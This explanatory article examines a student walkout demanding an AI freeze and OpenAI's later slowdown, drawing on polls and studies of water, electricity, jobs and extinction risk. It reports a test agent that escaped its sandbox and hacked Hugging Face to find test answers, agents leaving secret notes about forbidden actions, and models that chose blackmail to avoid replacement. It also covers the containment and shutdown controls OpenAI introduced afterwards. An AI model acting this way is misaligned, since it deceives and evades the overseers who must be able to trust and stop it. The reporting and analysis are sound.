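Congress could deal with the profits separately. In June, Sanders introduced a bill to create a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, as Cappelletti reported. Such a fund would give the public a share of what the leading companies earned during a freeze, but it wouldn't give their customers any alternatives to those companies.

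## The protesters' claims and the evidence for them

A freeze would have drawbacks, so the case for it depends on whether the harms the protesters claim are real and whether a freeze would reduce them. The two signs that KQED described were about political power and water. Irreplaceable also campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and human extinction.

### "We Didn't Elect Big Tech"

The protesters' best argument is that a few executives are making decisions that could affect everyone's work and safety, and that people who object have no way to overrule them. Car company executives are also unelected, but their companies have to meet federal safety standards. By the time of the rally, Congress had set no comparable standards for frontier models.

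Most Americans seem to agree. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent trusted them a lot. Asked whether AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," 86 percent said yes and 9 percent said no. The result is more impressive because the question mentioned a drawback. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found a smaller majority in August. Given two options, 59 percent chose strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25 percent chose minimal regulation to promote innovation.

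It is less clear whom the public would put in charge instead. The protesters wanted Congress to set the rules, but in a late September poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 39 percent of adults said neither party could do a good job of handling AI. According to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 23 percent trusted Democrats on the issue and 21 percent trusted Republicans. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, said the government was letting companies "do whatever they want." People can distrust Congress and still want it to act, but based on this poll, legislators have little reason to expect credit for doing so.

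Voters also had other priorities. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all the voters put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The title is a little unfair, since people can worry about extinction and still worry more about rent. But a member of Congress could reasonably conclude from the survey that they would lose few votes by ignoring AI. The September warnings may have changed that, and data centers had become a prominent issue in several major races by the fall.

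### Too fast, slower or stopped

In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing "too fast," 27 percent said the pace was "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow." The center interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found a similar share, 63 percent, in February, more than six months before AI company staff issued a burst of warnings in September. Those warnings may simply have reached people who already thought AI was moving too fast. The comparison isn't exact, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16 percent did.

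Opinion may have shifted more among Republicans. In a poll from May 29 to June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, the AP-NORC figures were 54 percent and 76 percent. Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI down, citing competition with China, and some Republicans may have followed him. Alternatively, the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans.

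Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a complete halt, or only a few more months of testing before each release. The question doesn't cover the drawbacks of slowing down, how long a slowdown would last or what China would do. About half of the adults in the same AP-NORC poll thought it was highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, so at least some of those who said "too fast" still wanted the technology to advance.

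A few pollsters have asked directly about stopping. Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for what US companies should do. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill, Common Dreams reported. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause since 2023, published Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

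| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which of four options is closest to your view of what AI companies should do? | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support; 25% oppose |
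| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Do you want an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% in favor |

Support for something like a freeze was therefore either 30 percent or about two thirds, depending on the question. The most likely explanation is that people who think AI is moving too fast will choose a pause when a poll gives them no other way to say so. When Quinnipiac let them choose between stopping and slowing down, more of them chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

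The Bryson Gillette survey illustrates how loosely people hold these preferences. In it, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause and 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. These add up to 137 percent, so at least 37 percent of the sample supported both. They may have meant a pause followed by slow development, which is roughly what Irreplaceable wants, or they may have been agreeing with anything that sounded cautious.

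The Data for Progress poll asked about a bill that combined a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so a voter who cared only about the ban could have said yes to both. The firm works mostly for progressive causes, and it ran the poll about a week after Sanders and Casar announced the bill, before most voters could have heard the case against it. Still, 63 percent of Republicans supported the bill, a high share for legislation proposed by Sanders.

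Irreplaceable could fairly tell a member of Congress that most voters would accept a temporary pause, but it would be wrong to say that most prefer one to every alternative. About three in ten do, which is still a large constituency for a demand that two dozen people made outside OpenAI.

### "Water For People, Not Data Centers"

Many data centers cool their machines by evaporating water on site. The power plants that supply their electricity also evaporate water, sometimes hundreds of miles away.

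The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced for Congress, gives the most thorough national estimate (Shehabi et al., 2024). It estimates that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons, about 12 times as much.

The larger number is less certain because it depends on how much of the evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs a researcher attributes to generating electricity. Those reservoirs would lose much of the same water even if every data center closed, and many also store water for farms and cities. For a dispute about a town's wells, the on-site figure is usually more relevant.

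Nationally, 17 billion gallons is very little. American irrigation, most of it on farms, used about 118 billion gallons a day in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. At that rate, irrigation uses as much water in about three and a half hours as data centers used for cooling in a year. Data centers have multiplied since 2023, but even if their annual on-site use had tripled, it would equal less than half a day of irrigation.

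A single data center can use enough water to matter to its neighbors. One that draws 100 megawatts all year, which is large but well short of the biggest AI sites, uses 876 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. With evaporative cooling, it might consume about one liter of water on site per kilowatt-hour, which is 231 million gallons a year, or about 634,000 gallons a day.

The average American uses about 82 gallons a day at home, so this data center would use as much water as the homes of 7,700 people. That is also enough to irrigate about 180 acres of alfalfa in a dry part of the West, assuming the crop needs four feet of water a year. The added demand would be noticeable in a town of 7,700, where it would double household demand on the wells, but it might not be in an irrigation district with tens of thousands of acres. The comparison with homes slightly understates the data center's effect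 on the local supply, because most water used indoors goes down a drain and can be treated and returned to a river, while water that evaporates from a cooling tower is lost.

Google's data centers in The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,000 people, used about 355 million gallons of water in 2021, or 29 percent of the city's water supply. American irrigation uses that much in just over four minutes. The city went to court to keep the figures from The Oregonian and released them only after a settlement. Residents who worry about a new data center often can't learn how much water it will use until after officials have approved it, and this secrecy is a stronger reason to object than any national total.

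However, in 2021 Google was running those buildings mainly for services other than chatbots. Data centers also handle email, video, banking and nearly everything else online. By the Berkeley estimate, servers with the specialized chips used for AI consumed a bit over 40 of the 176 terawatt-hours that US data centers used in 2023. AI's share has certainly grown since, but a protester who blames AI for all the water data centers use is exaggerating.

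Whether data centers compete with people for water depends partly on how they are cooled. Some circulate the same water in sealed pipes and cool it with fans and chillers, so they consume almost none on site. This uses more electricity, which may evaporate more water at a power plant. Others use treated wastewater instead of drinking water. A town in a dry region could require either method as a condition of approval, if it has the bargaining power and knows enough to ask.

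### Electricity and household bills

In March, 65 percent of adults in a Quinnipiac poll opposed building an AI data center in their community. Of those opposed, 72 percent cited electricity costs as a reason and 64 percent cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). In a survey at about the same time by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), only 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area, while 21 percent were in favor. Nearly a third took neither side, so local opinion may be less settled than it appears from the Quinnipiac poll.

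Irreplaceable says on its home page that AI is already "driving up electricity bills across the country." US data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, and Shehabi and colleagues expected that share to reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028.

The best evidence for that comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing data centers and expected ones that had not yet been built added $9.3 billion to the cost for the year beginning in June 2025, or 63 percent of the total. If households paid in proportion to their electricity use, a little under two fifths of the total, their share would be about $130 per household, or $11 a month.

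But a new customer doesn't always raise everyone else's bills. A utility has to pay for its poles, wires and power plants however much electricity it sells, so a big new customer can spread those costs more widely. Wiser and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, found that states where demand grew more between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Storms, wildfires, natural gas prices and the replacement of old equipment also pushed bills up in those years.

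These findings are compatible because a large customer lowers average costs while the grid has spare power and raises them once the utility has to build or buy more. Wiser and colleagues mostly studied years before the biggest AI data centers, and PJM was short of capacity by 2025. "Across the country" is therefore an exaggeration, but the claim was accurate for millions of households in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and it will probably become true in more places if data center construction continues to outpace the power supply.

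Irreplaceable also accuses AI companies of "wrecking our climate." Data centers' electricity use caused a little over 1 percent of US carbon dioxide emissions in 2023, which is too small a share to justify "wrecking." But the growth in emissions matters more than the level, because utilities are keeping some old coal and gas plants open to meet new demand.

Unions disagree about data centers. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, describes some as welcoming the jobs and others as fearing what AI will do to work. National Nurses United, the only union among the walkout's partners, supports a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause data center construction. So do the flight attendants' union and the American Association of University Professors. Data centers can give electricians years of well-paid work, however AI later affects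 office jobs.

### Jobs

On its walkout page, Irreplaceable says that AI companies are already "destroying jobs." In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65 percent of adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, and 18 percent thought it would increase it. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had found in March that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities. These forecasts come from people who mostly have no special knowledge of the labor market, so they are evidence of public anxiety rather than lost jobs.

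The strongest evidence of actual harm is about workers starting their careers. In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of payroll records covering millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, with software development and customer service near the top, and tracked employment by age. They also compared workers within the same company, so that a bad year for one employer would not look like an effect of AI. They found that since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen.

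A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap for young workers at 19 percent. The title of their new paper begins with *No Widespread Displacement*, which fairly describes the rest of the labor market.

A 19 percent gap doesn't mean that AI eliminated 19 percent of these jobs. Suppose two groups of occupations each started with 100 young workers. If the exposed group fell to 89 while the other grew to 110, the exposed group would be 19 percent smaller than the other but would have lost 11 jobs. Some of the 10 workers added to the other group may be people who would once have taken those jobs.

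*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Total employment in those occupations has not discernibly fallen.

Hiring can drop well before employment does. If employers in an occupation normally replace 10 percent of their workers each year, and hiring falls by a fifth, the workforce shrinks by only 2 percent in a year. A decline that small could easily be mistaken for ordinary economic fluctuation. French law also makes permanent employees expensive to dismiss, so a cautious French employer would probably stop hiring first. The French result may therefore be an early stage of what the Stanford economists found, or the effect may never grow.

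Statistics Canada reached a more skeptical conclusion, finding no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Young Canadians were getting hired less often, but this was also true in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began laying people off at about the time ChatGPT came out. Both are plausible causes, so any study that measures changes from late 2022 has to separate their effects from those of AI. The Stanford study does this best because it compares workers within the same company, but higher interest rates might still affect a company's junior programmers more than its junior accountants.

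Together, the studies make it likely that AI has closed some entry-level jobs to young people in a few occupations, mostly in the United States. They don't support the claim that it is destroying jobs across the economy. The evidence is strongest for entry-level coding work, which Ryan Dolinsky, the Purchase student, was worried about. Most others who worry about losing work to AI, including the 41 percent of workers in the Annenberg survey, fear losses that haven't yet appeared in the statistics. They may still be right, since the employment data reflect what employers did with last year's models.

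### "The people building AI say it could kill us all"

As evidence that AI could cause human extinction, Irreplaceable relies on statements by people at AI companies. It quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's safety methods: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the same post, Hubinger puts the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 percent.

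The quotation is accurate, but Irreplaceable leaves out that Hubinger also said "the risk from present models is low," as Common Dreams reported. The omission makes the warning more frightening but weakens the campaign's case, because low risk now and high risk later is the best reason to freeze new models while leaving the current ones alone.

Leo Gao's much shorter post said that, after five years at OpenAI, Gao thought AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down." It gave no probability and didn't mention a freeze. Sam Altman says in his quotation that AI could go very badly in two ways, but Irreplaceable includes only the first, losing control of the future to AI. None of the company employees quoted on the page calls for a freeze there, so their words are better evidence that AI is dangerous than that it should be frozen.

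A figure like 10 percent rests on judgment, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. The people who give such estimates usually reason in steps. Developers train AI systems instead of programming their goals directly, so they can't be sure what goals a system has. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to avoid being shut down or corrected. People might be unable to stop it if it were much more capable than they are. Those making the estimates assign each step a rough probability, and small differences at each step can produce very different results.

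Experiments provide some support for the earlier steps. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 AI models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one test, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and some rival models did so about 80 percent of the time. Nobody had told the models to do this, but the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. Blackmail in a fictional scenario also falls far short of showing that AI would kill everyone.

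Surveys of AI researchers suggest that Hubinger's concern is common, though his estimate is higher than most. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Most of these researchers study how to make AI work and have never had to estimate the risk of extinction, so their answers may not be much better informed than anyone else's.

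People with good records in forecasting were far less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, while that of skilled forecasters from outside the field was 0.38 percent. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuading each other, but hardly changed their estimates, which suggests that more discussion is unlikely to settle the matter. But many of the forecasters badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, so their low estimates deserve less weight than they did in 2022.

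Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case against treating extinction as the central problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a highly capable AI system doesn't automatically gain power over the world. Companies and governments take years to adopt a new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they can limit what a system has access to, monitor it and keep a way to shut it off. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a system with badly wrong goals would probably reveal them in a minor job before anyone trusted it with a major one. They also oppose policies that restrict control of AI to a few organizations, because they think society is safer when many people can study the technology and defend against it.

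Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better on jobs than on control. Adoption seems slow enough that most labor markets look normal. But companies have been quick to give AI systems access to computers and let them work for long periods without supervision, trust that Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to extend slowly. The argument also depends on a system's flaws showing up in testing, but a model capable enough to recognize a test might behave well until the test is over.

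A handful of quotations is also a poor guide to what AI researchers think on average. Hubinger and Gao both work on AI safety, which attracts people who already think AI might be dangerous. Colleagues who see little risk have no reason to post about it, and an advocacy group would have no reason to quote them. The objection that these researchers have a financial interest is weaker, because warning that your employer may kill everyone is a risky career move, and Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to say so more freely.

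Not all of the insiders were mainly afraid of extinction. Common Dreams also quoted Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left Google DeepMind after seven years over "severe concerns about the concentration of power" in the leading companies. The public leaned the same way in Quinnipiac's September poll, with 52 percent more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. In the same poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival," though that statement is easy to agree with because "could potentially" includes even very unlikely outcomes.

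No one can be confident that either Hubinger's 10 percent or the forecasters' 0.38 percent is right, but a government can conclude that a risk is worth reducing without settling on a number. If a tenth of the engineers who designed a bridge thought it would collapse, the city would close it before working out whether they were right. The size of the risk still affects how long a freeze would be worthwhile.

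### Believing the warning but not the executives

Irreplaceable cites Altman and Amodei to support its claims while telling the public not to let them run things. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and war, defends a similar position in *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group was not among the walkout's listed partners.

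Its director, Evan Greer, said in the September 14 statement that "we can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself" but should believe its leaders when they say the technology is dangerous. Greer wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and the communities AI affects most. The executives clearly thought they were the best people to write AI policy, which Greer called "horseshit."

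It can be reasonable to believe someone's confession while rejecting their advice. A factory owner who admits that the plant is leaking chemicals is probably telling the truth, since the admission invites lawsuits, but shouldn't choose the inspector. An AI executive's warning is only partly a confession, because telling investors that a product might overpower humanity also tells them how capable it is. The warnings of Altman and Amodei are therefore weaker evidence than those of Hubinger and Gao, who gain less from them, and much weaker than a test that outsiders can repeat.

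Greer's statement asks for "strict regulation" but doesn't endorse a freeze. The regulation would hold companies responsible for harm they have already done and prevent more, without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. A freeze could entrench today's leaders and would stop people from publishing better open models, so someone could share nearly all of the protesters' complaints about AI companies and still oppose their demand.

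### Which harms would a freeze reduce?

A freeze is best suited to the danger of extinction. If Hubinger is right that present models carry little risk, preventing anyone from building much stronger ones would keep the risk low for as long as the freeze held. But a temporary freeze would only postpone the danger unless researchers used the time to learn how to control stronger systems. That work might go more slowly without new models to study, though current models still have plenty of unexplained behavior.

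A freeze's effect on water and electricity use would depend on what companies did with the machines they would otherwise use for development. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training, and about $2 billion on running models for its users. A freeze would therefore free up a lot of capacity at first. OpenAI could save water and power by switching some of it off, but would more likely sell it to customers. In that case, existing data centers would keep running and neighbors would notice little change.

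A freeze might reduce new data center construction. Companies are building partly because they expect to train much larger models, and investors might pay for fewer buildings if Congress prohibited those models. A town still considering a proposal could therefore benefit more from a freeze than The Dalles would, although a pause on construction would address the building directly. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement who was running for Congress in Michigan, asked for "a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction." His demand matches the signs outside OpenAI better than the slogan "Freeze AI Now" does.

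Even a construction pause would not undo the costs that customers are already paying in their household electricity bills. State regulators could help more by charging data centers for the power plants and lines they need, so that other customers don't have to pay for them.

A freeze would not give the public much more control over current AI. Congress would make one large decision about future models, which partly answers the complaint about unelected executives. But the same executives would still decide how ChatGPT treats teenagers and which police departments can buy AI systems. Those uses would need separate rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards, which suggests that such rules would be more popular than a freeze.

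A freeze would address the protesters' concern about jobs less well than their other concerns. The gap the Stanford economists found grew from 13 to 19 percent in about a year, although the two figures may not be exactly comparable. Better models may have caused some of that growth, and a freeze would prevent further growth from that cause. But some probably came from employers still learning to use existing models, which would continue under a freeze. A freeze would most help people whose work current AI can't do, such as experienced programmers, and would least help the graduates whom AI may already have shut out of jobs.

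Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he imagined "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on Interstate 35. The software that drives a truck probably falls well below any limit on computing power that Congress would set for frontier models, so a freeze might not delay the trucks.

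## OpenAI's response and what followed

There is no known comment from OpenAI on the October 20 rally, though a brief statement to one reporter would be easy to miss. In July, the company reportedly declined to comment on the much larger march that began at its headquarters.

OpenAI often doesn't respond to questions about protests at all. It did not respond to Platformer about the March picket, in which about three dozen people protested its Pentagon contract. It also did not respond to KQED about an arrest outside its offices before the Stop AI trial, though a lawyer for Sam Altman declined to comment. Silence in October would therefore be very weak evidence of what the company thought of the rally. Responding to two dozen people on a sidewalk would mostly have given their demand more publicity.

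It is much easier to establish what OpenAI thought about slowing down, because its leaders had talked about little else for two months.

### The slowdown that began in August

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly secure test area, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to its test. Other agents had left each other secret notes about how to do forbidden things (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*, NPR).

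On August 18, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which gave two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

News reports differed on how much OpenAI had stopped. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. Ruwitch reported a two-week pause on Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 16 days after announcing the slowdown. The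 slowdown therefore affected the company's most advanced work but probably not all of its development.

Still, a leading AI company had stopped some frontier work over safety and said so publicly. Mia Glaese, who oversees evaluations of OpenAI's models, told Ruwitch that she was personally "very supportive" of finding a way to slow down or pause more broadly "when we think it's necessary." It isn't clear whether "we" meant OpenAI, the industry or society, and the protesters' main complaint was about who decides.

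In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

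Altman went further at a staff meeting, where he talked about possibly coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, which cited Bloomberg. This was close to the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race had demanded in March and July, although raising an idea with staff falls well short of making a public promise. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training costs a company less when it can use the same chips to serve paying customers.

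After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development on September 12, Altman wrote in a post, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*).

Irreplaceable quotes a statement Altman made on September 14 about losing control to AI. It left out the second danger in that statement, which may have been too few people or companies controlling AI. Altman had warned in August about a handful of companies or people controlling the technology while everyone else lost their say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). That warning is nearly the same as the complaint on the sign "We Didn't Elect Big Tech," which was aimed partly at him.

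Altman also said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access much like that of employees. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but didn't think the company had to wait for a law before acting. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), which covered these commitments, also reported that OpenAI was postponing its stock market debut until at least 2027 while it worked on safety.

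### Where OpenAI and the protesters disagreed

OpenAI had already agreed that AI development should slow down when protesters demanded this outside its office on October 20. The two sides disagreed about how far to go and who should be in charge.

| Question | The October protesters | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Could people lose control to AI? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it dangerous for a few companies to control AI? | Yes | Yes, according to Altman |
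| Should AI development slow down? | Yes | Yes, preferably across the industry |
| Should work on more powerful models stop now? | Yes | Only where safeguards are inadequate |
| What would allow the work to resume? | Rules set by the public and Congress | Evidence that the safeguards are good enough |
| Who would judge? | The public and Congress | Mainly the developers, with outside evaluators and shared standards |

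The protesters wanted development to stop unless lawmakers allowed it. OpenAI's approach, set out on September 28 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, was to continue unless there was a safety problem. A safety case is an organized argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and nuclear power and aviation companies write them. OpenAI wanted to require developers to produce safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and hoped these would eventually be as thorough as safety cases. It called that goal an "aspirational north star," partly because each new level of AI ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

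Under OpenAI's approach, a company with an excellent safety case could train its next model, but under a freeze it could not. If the safety case were poor, both approaches would stop the training, provided that someone was willing to reject it. A protester might reasonably ask why an AI company under pressure from rivals should approve its own model when an airline can't approve its own aircraft. OpenAI could answer that it had invited outside evaluators in and welcomed federal standards, but evaluators working inside a company can't necessarily stop a training run.

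OpenAI had also promised, in a September 9 policy post, to promote international methods for "determining when and how development should slow or stop." This went further than the protesters' October demand in that the protesters addressed only Congress, but it was also weaker because a company can promote a method for years without stopping development.

The two sides were further apart on jobs. Altman told Axios that OpenAI did not want to "suck up all value" and wanted the whole global economy to succeed (Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026)). Insurance Journal reported that, around the same time, he told Bloomberg TV the industry had not done enough to communicate AI's potential benefits. Better communication is unlikely to satisfy students who expect AI to take their first jobs.

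### The November rules and GPT-6.2 Astra

On November 18, four weeks after the rally, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. It describes how the company contains models during research, tests and monitors them when employees start using them, and guards against misuse and misbehavior after release.

According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research work, staff can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

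The automatic stop is probably the more useful of the two. The agent in July was already supposed to be offline, so a rule against internet access would not have been enough to stop it. The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, but noticing that an agent is misbehaving could take far longer.

These measures make it safer to build a more powerful model but don't prevent OpenAI from building one. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked the model second overall in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

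OpenAI could fairly describe the release as pacing, because it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But to supporters of a freeze, GPT-6.2 Astra was another powerful system released before Congress had set any rules. Even a freeze that began on October 20 might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI may have already finished training the model.

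OpenAI later moved somewhat closer to the protesters' position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from December 1, describes a post by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company that called for limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. The summary is weaker evidence than the post itself.

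By this account, the first check would measure how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check, and the freeze proposal has a similar gap.

One of OpenAI's suggested measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so perplexity could miss much of the progress from the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. The company wants to use perplexity alongside other tests, which would help if those tests measured dangerous abilities directly.

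### The walkout's organizers and partners

Irreplaceable is not known to have published a national turnout figure or an account of the day. It had also asked people to sign its freeze petition, and the number of signatures would better indicate the campaign's reach than the size of one crowd. The next stage of its plan is the coalition it hopes to assemble in 2027.

One of its partners, Public Citizen, went to court first. On November 12, it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Irreplaceable's walkout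 page had used executives' warnings similarly.

If the suit succeeded, it could produce something close to a freeze without a vote in Congress. California's main law of this kind, the Unfair Competition Law, lets a judge order a company to stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court ruled in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna that an organization can meet this requirement if it had to spend resources countering a practice that threatened its mission.

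Winning such an order would be much harder than getting a court to hear the case. California judges can refuse to issue one when it would require them to settle complicated economic policy that lawmakers or regulators are better placed to handle, and whether five companies may keep developing frontier AI is a very clear example. The executives' warnings would help show that the danger is serious, but not that a judge is the right person to deal with it.

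Because of September's antitrust suit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division now faced some plaintiffs who thought they were slowing AI development and others who thought they weren't stopping it.

The next San Francisco march was on Saturday, November 14, two days after Public Citizen sued. No reliable turnout figure is available. July's march drew 200 to 400 people. A larger crowd in November would suggest that the movement was growing, but it wouldn't show whether people came because of the walkout, the September warnings or the new lawsuit.

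Anthropic also came under pressure. On November 18, the day before its shares began trading, several prominent academics signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company." The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized the statement. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also objected that in February the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

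The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of MIT, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the statement can't be read as a petition for a freeze. But it shows that calling for slower development did not protect Anthropic from criticism, and that critics used the company's warnings against it.

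### The response in Congress

There is no known reaction in Congress to the walkout. Irreplaceable's page quotes two senators, Bernie Sanders and Chris Murphy of Connecticut, but both quotations date from early September. Murphy said AI companies were in a "blind race" and that the problem "can easily be solved," but he did not say in the quoted passage that a freeze was the solution.

The rally on October 20 came at a poor time for getting an answer from Congress, because elections for the House and a third of the Senate were two weeks away and a new Congress would take office in January. Silence from a legislator campaigning in another state is weak evidence that the legislator opposed the demand or had even heard of it.

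New co-sponsors for the Sanders-Casar bill would be better evidence of influence, especially if they represented districts where students had walked out and cited those students when signing on. A hearing on the bill would be stronger evidence than a supportive social media post, though the September warnings could also lead to one.

### What can the rally take credit for?

The rally clearly led to some news coverage. KQED published a story and photographs, and readers learned that some of their neighbors wanted a freeze. Everything else that happened in the following weeks is much harder to attribute to the rally.

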